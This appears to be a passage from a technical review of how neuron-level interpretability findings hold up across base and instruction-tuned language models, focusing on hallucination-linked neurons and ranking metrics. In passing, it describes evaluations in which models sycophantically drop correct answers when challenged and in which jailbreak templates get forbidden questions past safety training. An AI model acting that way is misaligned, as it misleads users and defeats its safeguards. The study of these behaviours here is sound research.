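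A model can also contain readable information that a given output doesn't use. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports learned features that had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88 for a property of the recorded events but were not among the features that affected the output studied. That network is very different from a language model, but the same logic applies. If the part of the network that uses a feature changes, the feature's effect changes too, and a probe on the feature can't detect it.

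### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation measures a neuron's effect with the rest of the model intact, so a neuron can lose its effect because another neuron has learned the same function. For example, a later unit might add its input to $m$, up to a maximum of 3 logits. In the base model, only neuron A feeds this unit, with an input of 3, and ablating A lowers $m$ by 3 logits. After fine-tuning, neuron B feeds it another 3. The unit still adds 3 logits, but ablating either neuron alone now leaves $m$ unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 3. The formula correctly gives zero for each single ablation, but adding the two estimates gives zero for the pair instead of 3.

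Yavuz found a milder form of this redundancy in real models answering two-step questions. Patching several neurons together had, on average, only 78 to 83% of the sum of their separate effects. Redundancy could also explain some of the turnover when researchers repeat a search after fine-tuning. Herring and colleagues selected 200 neurons each for questions about capitals and for subject–verb agreement. Only 12 to 29% of the neurons on the instruct model's list were also on the base model's, which they take to mean that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. But where several groups of neurons can do the same job, small changes in their strength may be enough to change which neurons are selected.

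Other neurons can also compensate for a loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model is missing, another layer makes up for part of it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is its contribution to the correct token's logit along the direct path alone, with the actual change in the logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit drops by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the replacement.

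Part of the explanation is that some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the later neuron seems to have repaired the other 0.7. For one late attention head in Llama-7B, the final-layer neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons do this depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

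Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such cancellation is always present and that ablation only releases it. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured how much other units contributed at each setting. Of 81 later units, 68 had contributions that rose or fell steadily with the neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between reasonably well, with out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

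If compensation is roughly linear, the effect formula already includes it, because the gradient covers every later response to a small change. In the example above, the gradient is therefore 0.3, not 1. Compensation then misleads only people who look at direct effects. The formula becomes inaccurate when the response is nonlinear, and Ahmad and colleagues found that compensation levelled off once they pushed the signal beyond its natural range.

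Training can therefore change a neuron's effect by changing the neurons that oppose it. Opposition tended to be stronger where the first neuron's write vector aligned better with the later neuron's read weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), and training can alter either the vector or the weights.

### Equal effects, different behaviour

A neuron can have the same effect on the logits in two models but seem to have no effect in one of them if we count only changed answers. Suppose a chat model's logit for answer A is 2 higher than its logit for answer B, and one neuron contributes 3 logits to this margin. Ablating the neuron lowers the margin to −1, so the model's answer changes from A to B. In the base model, the neuron also contributes 3 logits, but the margin starts at −5. Ablation lowers it to −8, so the model answers B with or without the neuron.

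Probabilities have the same problem. If these are the only two answers, the same 3-logit change lowers the probability of A from 88% to 27% in the chat model (61 percentage points) and from 0.7% to 0.03% in the base model (less than one point).

Yavuz's results on two-step questions are consistent with this. In the four cases where patching failed to flip the model's preference, the starting margin was at least 4.6 logits. Among the cases that did flip, he found separate subsets of neurons that could each cause the flip in 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. Still, it implies that a variant could appear to have fewer redundant neurons just because it is more confident.

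Post-training can change margins greatly. On the true/false task, the overall verdict was three to seven times as strong in the instruction-tuned models as in their base versions. A push that flips the base model's answer might therefore not flip the tuned model's. It might instead flip only the tuned model's answer, if the base model already gives the answer that the push favours. This could also matter for the refusal neurons that Herring and colleagues switched off, if their base models already seldom refused.

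Measuring the margin directly avoids much of the problem, and so does varying the strength of the intervention. Arora and colleagues multiplied the normal activation of their state-capital neuron by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers at each step. Such a curve can show that a neuron is pushing the output towards a flip before the flip happens.

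### Where the formula breaks down

The formula extrapolates from a small change to a large one. If an intervention changes an activation by $\delta$, the exact change in $m$ is

$$m'(z_j)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}m''(z_j)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

and the formula keeps only the first term. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching when they use it in place of real interventions. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with real patching for connections between components and found a weak relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

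Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the error in the estimated effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from nonlinearity in the rest of the network, not in the component itself. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates far worse.

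The second-order term accounts for much of the error for attention heads and for neurons measured before their nonlinearity. For neurons measured after it, which is closer to $z_j$, including the term reduced the error by only 2 to 7%. Zhang and Wang think this is because the output responds almost linearly to these activations. That would support using the formula, although a small second-order correction doesn't prove that the remaining error is small.

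The linear estimate can fail badly for attention. *AtP* (2024) points out that the gradient is misleading when attention weights are saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For example, a weight of 0.01 reaches about 0.5 when its score rises by 4.6, but the linear estimate predicts less than 0.06. A neuron that feeds into such a score could therefore look unimportant in the linear estimate and still redirect attention when scaled up.

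Normalisation adds another nonlinearity, because the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its size before computing the logits. If ablation makes the stream smaller, the divisor shrinks too, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but shrinks the divisor enough to scale all logits up by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. For Ahmad and colleagues' neurons, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They had swapped activations between opposite statements, which need not shrink the stream as removing a head's output does.

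However, normalisation isn't the main source of error in the estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation layers, and the first-order estimates were no more accurate for the fine-tuned version.

### When activity changes and the effect survives

Training acts on the model's outputs, so it doesn't have to preserve the individual factors in the formula. For example, an activation can fall from 4 to 2 while the dot product rises from 0.5 to 1, leaving the effect at 2 logits.

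A gated neuron's activations can be rescaled without changing its output. Doubling the up-projection vector $u_j$ doubles every activation, since only the gate passes through the nonlinearity, and halving the write vector then restores the original output. The correlation between the old and new activations is 1, but comparing their averages or applying a fixed threshold would suggest that the neuron has changed. The sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe gives a correlation of −1 with no change in function, although small training steps are unlikely to reverse a vector's direction.

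Yavuz's capital-city neurons suggest a more realistic case. If training scrambled the small variation around their steady value, the correlation on these questions could fall to zero, even though zeroing the neurons would still cut the margin by about as much as before. A correlation over general text can also drop because a neuron responds differently to computer code, for example, even if its activity on the relevant prompts has not changed.

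These cases are different from the behaviour itself surviving. If one neuron becomes inactive and another takes over its function, the model behaves as before, but the finding about the first neuron no longer holds.

### Experiments on fine-tuned models

The clearest controlled example of a model keeping information but using it differently comes from small models trained on artificial tasks. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on strings of letters to do several tasks, including counting how often "a" occurred. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

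When pre-training included very little counting of "b", the model used this shortcut and lost the ability to report the count of "a". Jain and colleagues then looked for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the old task. With a fine-tuning learning rate a hundredth of the pre-training average, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and lowered accuracy on the new task. Linear probes on the residual stream could still recover the count of "a" after fine-tuning, about as well as in the original model. They recovered it less well when the learning rate was ten times higher and the shortcut was present.

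So the model still computed the old count, but a few neurons had changed how it affected the output. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. The wrapper could change $\nabla m$ in the formula while the activations that carry the count stayed much the same. But the experiment doesn't establish this for individual neurons, because the probes used the whole residual stream and nobody compared any one neuron's effect before and after fine-tuning. The shortcut was also there by design, and real post-training data may not offer such an easy one.

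In the same paper, the researchers trained models to write simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. Probes could still detect the feature inside the models. Under one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with twists fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps it was 81% or 69%, compared with 44%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only a few stories, but the share was higher than the control's in all four of these comparisons.

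In a later test on full-sized language models, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the true/false experiment on the base versions of all four models, using the same neurons and only statements that both versions judged correctly. The later units they singled out for comparison compensated in both versions, so units at the same positions kept these causal roles, but the strength of their effects often changed. In Mistral, with the signal pushed well beyond its natural range, one neuron's contribution reached 1.78 logits in the instruct model and 0.30 in the base model. In Gemma, another neuron's contribution reached nearly the same value in both versions, 3.97 and 3.79.

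Compensation restored a larger share of the verdict lost to the intervention in the base models than in the instruct models. The share was 22 to 27% in base Qwen2.5-7B and 9 to 10% in the instruct version, and the gap in Mistral was similar. Two variants can therefore compensate to different degrees for the same intervention, even when the same neurons do the compensating. But each version's intervention used that version's own activations, so the difference could come from changes in how active the neurons were, in how the later layers responded, or both.

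## Hallucination-associated neurons in base and instruction-tuned models

The most explicit claim that a neuron-level finding survives post-training concerns hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false answers. Gao and colleagues (December 2025) report that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons, which they call H-neurons, predicts when an instruction-tuned model will answer a question wrongly. They also report that these neurons drive a wider tendency to go along with whatever the prompt asks, and that they originate in pre-training. Their evidence for the pre-training origin is how well a probe works on the base models and how little the neurons' weights changed. Neither test measures how the neurons affect a base model's output.

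### How the study finds the neurons

Gao and colleagues started from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer general-knowledge questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. Refusals did not count as wrong answers. The filter removes lucky guesses and occasional slips, but it also removes every question that the model answers correctly only some of the time, so the training set is easier than ordinary use.

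GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, such as a name or a date. For every token, the researchers measured each neuron's contribution with a score called CETT:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\|z_j w_j\|}{\|\sum_k z_k w_k\|} = \frac{|z_j|\,\|w_j\|}{\|\sum_k z_k w_k\|}$$

The numerator is the length of the vector that neuron $j$ adds to the residual stream, and the denominator is the length of the whole layer's output. With an activation of 4, a write vector of length 0.5 and a layer output of length 40, the score is 0.05. The scores in a layer usually add up to more than 1, because the neurons' contributions partly cancel.

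For comparing variants, CETT has an advantage over raw activations because it stays the same if a neuron's up-projection vector doubles and its write vector halves. However, it ignores direction, so activations of −4 and 4 get the same score although they push the output in opposite directions, and two write vectors of equal length get the same score wherever they point. The effect formula uses the dot product of $w_j$ with the gradient, but CETT includes only the length of $w_j$.

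Each response gave two averages per neuron, one over the answer tokens and one over the remaining tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, meaning the answer tokens of true answers and the remaining tokens of both. The probe used an L1 penalty, and the neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. (One printed formula labels true answers as the positive class, which would reverse the meaning of the weights, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

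Including the remaining tokens discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active throughout a response, but it also requires the probe to separate answers from filler words. A neuron that is equally active on true and false answers can get a positive weight because it helps with this separation, while neurons with negative weights pick out the true answers. A positive weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron is more active on false answers than on true ones.

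H-neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, depending on the model. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B (458,752), that would be about 5 to 160. The number depends on the penalty's strength, which the researchers chose using the sum of two scores. One was the probe's accuracy on held-out data, and the other was the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second score favours sets of neurons that a model can lose without getting more questions wrong, so good TriviaQA accuracy under suppression is partly a result of the selection.

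### Detection and over-compliance in the tuned models

Gao and colleagues tested the probes under harder conditions than in training, sampling only one answer per question and giving the probe only the answer tokens. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The probes predicted errors in all six models, which came from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) replicated the detection result in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant. They put Gao and colleagues' gains in accuracy at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

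To test whether H-neurons also affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured compliance in four ways:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise. A compliant model answers without correcting it.
- FaithEval supplies a passage with made-up information and then asks about it. A compliant model adopts the passage's claims.
- The sycophancy test challenges an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A compliant model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
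- The jailbreak test wraps 390 forbidden questions in templates designed to get around safety training. A compliant model provides harmful information, as judged by GPT-4o.

Amplifying the neurons made the models more compliant. Gao and colleagues therefore see hallucination as one form of over-compliance, in which a model answers because it was asked to, even if it lacks the information. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

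The paper's methods section doesn't describe a control that scales the same number of random neurons. This matters most for the sycophancy test, because a model that had become less accurate would also switch from right to wrong answers more often. The paper shows mathematically that multiplying one neuron's activation by a factor multiplies its CETT score by nearly the same factor. This confirms that the intervention changes the size of the neuron's contribution as intended, but it doesn't show that compliance has to change in proportion.

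### Two tests of origin

Gao and colleagues then applied the probes they had trained on the instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. A base model continues text and may not answer a question, so they added "Answer:" on a new line after each question and stopped the model at the end of its first line. They scored the probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the old threshold.

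AUROC was well above chance in all six base models on all three datasets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the Mistral family. This is good evidence for the detection claim that base models already contain information separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and that a probe fitted to the tuned model can use it. The result is more impressive because CETT's denominator depends on every neuron in a layer. If tuning doubles the length of one layer's output but leaves an H-neuron there unchanged, that neuron's score halves. Uneven changes across layers could therefore have scrambled the probe's ranking of answers, but evidently they did not destroy it.

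Still, comparing the frozen probe with chance is a weak test. A more informative comparison would be with a frozen probe trained on other neurons of the tuned model. If that probe transferred equally well, the transfer would reflect the similarity of the two models more than anything particular to H-neurons. The original probe also seems to include the neurons with negative weights, which are not H-neurons, so the transfer result applies to the whole probe rather than to H-neurons alone. The researchers did not run a fresh search on the base models, so it is unclear whether a probe trained there would identify the same neurons.

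Their other test measured how much instruction tuning had changed the neurons' weights. For each neuron's up-projection vector, they computed the drift

$$\Delta_j^{\mathrm{up}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(u_j^{\mathrm{base}}, u_j^{\mathrm{tuned}}\bigr)$$

and did the same for the write vector to get $\Delta_j^{\mathrm{down}}$. They converted both to standard scores by subtracting the mean over neurons and dividing by the standard deviation, then averaged the two. Finally, they ranked all neurons by this average on a scale from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). If H-neurons were no different from other neurons, their mean rank would be about 0.5. It was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, where the difference from other neurons was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

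Gao and colleagues call this "parameter inertia" and conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves existing hallucination circuits. In Mistral-Small, H-neurons were among the least changed neurons. But a mean of 0.58 indicates only a slight tendency towards stability.

The drift score also leaves out the gate vector $g_j$, so a neuron could have an entirely new gate and still rank as unchanged. The frozen probe partly compensates for this, because a radically different gate would probably have disrupted the activations the probe uses. Averaging the two standard scores can also hide changes. Suppose a neuron's up-projection drift is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and its write-vector drift is 0.5 above it. The average is −0.5, so the neuron counts as more stable than most, even though its write vector, which determines what it adds to the output, moved more than usual.

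The selection method may favour neurons with low drift. CETT is larger for neurons with long write vectors, and an L1 probe tends to select inputs with a wide range because they need smaller weights (unless the researchers rescaled the inputs, which the methods section doesn't mention). A long vector also turns less under an update of a given size. A perpendicular change of length 0.01 gives a vector of length 1 a drift of 0.00005, and a vector of length 2 a quarter of that. Comparing H-neurons with other neurons whose weight vectors are equally long would show how much of the H-neurons' stability is due to vector length.

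The main gap is that the paper's main text describes Gao and colleagues scaling H-neurons only in the tuned models, so the results don't show whether amplifying these neurons in a base model would make it more compliant. Instruction tuning could have changed how later layers respond to the neurons, so the circuit may differ even if the neurons themselves are preserved.

Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests and correct users' mistakes, so it could plausibly change how H-neurons affect these behaviours. Testing these behaviours also makes the missing experiment harder to do, because a base model that seldom refuses anything has little room to become more compliant on the jailbreak test.

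### A null result for wrong answers

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested similar neurons directly on wrong answers. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task: general knowledge, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. They trained a separate L1 probe for each combination of model and task, then tested it on the other tasks.

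The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Some probes did much worse than chance. A probe trained on code for Nemotron-Mini-4B had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their tasks differ in format as well as subject. The general-knowledge task is open-ended, while the other five have two to five fixed options. In a fixed-option task, a model may make most of its mistakes when it picks one particular option, and a probe could then learn to recognise that option rather than errors. On another task, such a probe would fail or give reversed predictions. The TriviaQA probes in the original study did work on BioASQ, which covers a different subject but also calls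 for short answers.

The selected neurons also vary within a single task. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each probe with different random seeds, the Jaccard similarity between the resulting lists averaged 0.467. For lists of equal length, that is an overlap of about 64%. Two lists can therefore differ even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

Vaddi and Vaddi ran the causal test on three of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 held-out questions per task. They scaled the top neurons for each task by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, and did the same to randomly chosen neurons. Setting the top neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points on the task they were selected for (p = 0.316). If this average covers all 3,600 combinations of model and question, the net change is about seven answers. Tripling the activations lowered the rate by 0.06 percentage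 points on the same task and by 0.42 points on other tasks. None of the effects were statistically significant, and scaling random neurons changed almost nothing.

Lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.19 points, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of zeroing runs from a decrease of 0.2 points to an increase of 0.6. An average effect of several points would probably have shown up. However, the result reflects only the net change in wrong answers, so correcting 100 answers and spoiling 107 others would look the same as spoiling only seven.

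### Different outcomes and hidden effects

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that they measured different outcomes. Gao and colleagues found an effect on compliance, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi counted wrong answers. A neuron might make a model more willing to answer without affecting which answer it gives. Five of the six tasks ask the model to choose from fixed options, which gives it little chance to admit ignorance, so a change in its willingness to answer would hardly show. Even in the open-ended task, replacing a false answer with "I don't know" makes the model more honest but doesn't raise its accuracy.

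Vaddi and Vaddi also selected neurons differently from Gao and colleagues. They defined CETT as the activation times the length of the write vector, keeping the sign and not dividing by the layer's output, and they labelled each question by one answer instead of ten. Their neurons may therefore not be the ones Gao and colleagues would have chosen in the same models, so the null result is not a direct failure to replicate.

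A third possibility is that the neurons did affect the logits, but not enough to change many answers. Vaddi and Vaddi would have missed such an effect because they took the model's most likely token at each step and recorded only whether the answer was right.

### Is the signal redundant?

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the tendency to hallucinate is spread redundantly over many neurons, so removing a few makes little difference. There is some evidence that the selected neurons are interchangeable as predictors. In three experiments on Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons the probe had not selected. However, zeroing small sets of selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in that model and by 0.9 points in its medical variant.

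But neurons that can replace one another as predictors may not have the same effect on the output. Redundancy can explain the failed ablations only if the remaining neurons also produce the effect of the ablated ones.

The amplification results count against the simplest version of this explanation. If several neurons each make a false answer more likely, removing one may do little because the others still have their effect. Tripling that neuron's output should still make the false answer more likely, unless the later layers have already reached their maximum response. Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect in either direction. Either the response had levelled off, the effects were too small to change answers, or the neurons have little to do with which answer the model gives.

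*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, seems at first to offer stronger evidence of redundancy. It trained probes on single layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three medical models. Selecting the most informative neurons helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. In every model, a probe using 500 random neurons from the layer had an AUROC within 0.007 of the best probe.

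Much of this score may come from identifying which dataset a question came from. The reported hallucination rates match those of the four datasets pooled together, and the rates differ greatly between datasets. Meditron-7B hallucinated in 74% of its answers to one set of medical exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to a set of automatically generated questions. A classifier that scored each question solely by its dataset's hallucination rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.796 for the actual probe.

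| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

The last column follows from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers in each dataset. Exam questions differ so much from questions about research papers that almost any few hundred neurons could probably tell them apart. Telling them apart could explain nearly the whole score in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, where probes trained and tested on just one of the two sets of exam questions had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.61. The result for Llama is more convincing because its probes scored 0.785 and 0.859 on those two sets, and even random neurons did far better on the pooled data than they could by identifying the dataset alone.

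Vankadaru and colleagues also found no reliable way to change answers through the selected neurons. Intervening on them moved the output measure by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 comparisons across models and datasets was significant after correction for multiple tests. But some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, and each intervention acted on a single layer. If the probes mostly learned to recognise datasets, there is also little reason to expect their neurons to control hallucination, whether or not the signal is redundant.

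### Does the number of neurons matter?

Vaddi and Vaddi also suggest that accuracy may have stayed the same because they changed too few neurons, less than 0.1% of the total. They don't state how many, which makes this hard to assess. But the H-neurons that affected compliance were also well below 0.1% of the total, so the small number could explain the unchanged accuracy only if changing accuracy requires a larger intervention than changing compliance does.

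In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report that similarly small sets of neurons affect factual accuracy. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (the document's permanent identifier). For each field, they trained a sparse probe on CETT scores 20 times, each time on a random half of the data, and kept the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs and had positive weights. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of nearly 1.8 million. The table gives each field's percentage accuracy when the researchers scaled that field's neurons.

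| Field | Neurons scaled | No change | Set to zero | Doubled | Multiplied by 4 | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Quadrupling the activations lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031). However, quadrupling the title neurons' activations also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown of the model than a specific increase in false titles. The study has no control that amplifies random neurons, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

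Suppression gave more mixed results. It raised accuracy by more than 6 points for titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references and could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues emphasise that suppressing the selected neurons did better than suppressing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). But much of that advantage arises because suppressing random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. That is a surprisingly large drop from suppressing at most a few hundred neurons, and Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no change from their random control.

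The citation study therefore makes it plausible that small sets of neurons can affect factual accuracy, especially when strongly amplified, but it is weak evidence that suppressing them prevents errors. Chen and colleagues also studied only one tuned model and did not repeat the intervention on its base version.

Compliance is a more promising outcome than factual errors for a causal test of transfer, because there is stronger evidence that H-neurons affect it in tuned models. FaithEval would be a reasonable place to start because its questions are multiple-choice. Researchers could compare the logits of the misleading and correct options in both the base and tuned models, even if the base model doesn't follow instructions well.

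## What rank-stability measures capture and miss

Much of the evidence that hallucination-associated neurons survive instruction tuning comes from ranks. AUROC ranks a model's answers, the drift measure ranks its neurons, and repeating a search ranks neurons by importance. Ranks let us compare models whose activations and weights differ in scale, but they don't capture changes that leave the order the same.

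### Ranking inputs by activation

Researchers can rank inputs by a neuron's activation or by a probe's score. In symbols, with $s^+$ for the score of a random positive case and $s^-$ for that of a random negative one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Without labels, they can run the same $n$ inputs through two variants and compare the two orders with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s two ranks,

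$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

AUROC and Spearman's correlation use only the order of the scores, so they don't reflect the size of the activations or where zero falls among them. If every activation changes sign, an AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.2 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8 becomes −0.8.

Cavus and colleagues trained a probe to detect wrong answers on NQ-Open, using Gemma 3 4B, and applied it unchanged to BioASQ. The probe still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.809. But its threshold was badly placed for the new dataset, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) was only 0.540, where 0.5 is chance.

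AUROC also depends on the choice of inputs. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, built detectors for prompts that ask a model to look up a website's domain name or IP address in a short record. Their neurons are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not feed-forward neurons. The neuron with the largest causal effect in Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out prompts from the original source, but the same neuron in the same model had an AUROC of 0.285 on prompts built from other network records and trivia questions. When Gao and colleagues tested their frozen probes, each base model generated its own answers, so any difference in AUROC between a base model and its tuned version could come from the answers as well as the neurons.

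### Ranking neurons by drift

If $\Delta_j$ is the drift of neuron $j$ and there are $N$ neurons, the drift rank is

$$r_j = \frac{\#\{i : \Delta_i > \Delta_j\}}{N-1}$$

A neuron with a drift rank of 0.97, the average for H-neurons in Mistral-Small, moved less than 97% of the other neurons did, but it may still have moved a long way. If heavy fine-tuning gave every neuron a drift between 0.40 and 0.50, evenly spread, the neuron at rank 0.97 would have a drift of 0.403, and its weight vector would have turned by 53 degrees. After light reinforcement learning, all drifts might be below 0.0001, and even the most changed neuron, at rank 0, would have turned by less than one degree.

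If every neuron drifted twice as far, the ranks would stay the same, so the average ranks that Gao and colleagues report don't show in which model the H-neurons moved least. If they also reported the median drift of the H-neurons and of all neurons, readers could tell, but they still wouldn't know whether the neurons' effects had changed.

The average drift rank of a random set of $n$ neurons has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$. Most random sets of 10 neurons average between 0.32 and 0.68, and most sets of 100 average between 0.44 and 0.56. An average of 0.58, the lower bound for the Gemma and Llama models, could therefore easily arise by chance in a list of 10 neurons but would be unlikely to in a list of 100.

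### Ranking neurons by importance

After scoring every neuron's importance in two variants, researchers can apply Spearman's formula to neurons instead of inputs. Kendall's tau is an alternative that counts pairs of neurons. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked neurons in each variant. If $A$ and $B$ are these two sets, their Jaccard similarity is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. Some papers report the shared fraction $o = |A\cap B|/k$ instead, and the two are easy to confuse. The Jaccard similarity equals $o/(2-o)$, so a shared fraction of 0.60 is a Jaccard similarity of 0.43.

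Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids a fixed cut-off. It compares the top $d$ neurons of each ranking, $A_d$ and $B_d$, at every depth $d$, and gives greater depths less weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

The researcher chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the first 100 depths carry 63% of the weight.

These measures can disagree almost completely. Suppose the top 100 of $N = 100{,}000$ neurons trade places with 100 random neurons from further down. Each of the 200 neurons moves a random distance of up to $N$ places, and the average squared distance is about $N^2/3$. The squared differences then sum to about $200N^2/3$, so Spearman's correlation is about $1 - 400/N$, or 0.996, even though none of the original top 100 neurons are still in the top 100. The table also gives the opposite case, in which the top 100 stay where they are and the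 other 99,900 are shuffled.

| Change to the ranking | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Top-100 overlap | RBO, $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 trade places with random others | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Top 100 stay, the rest are shuffled | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.85 |

Claims about a behaviour usually concern a short list of neurons, so correlations over all neurons are the wrong measure for them. Top-k overlap suits these claims better, but with k = 100 it treats a neuron that slips from 100th to 101st place the same as one that falls to last. RBO reduces this problem, but its result depends on $p$.

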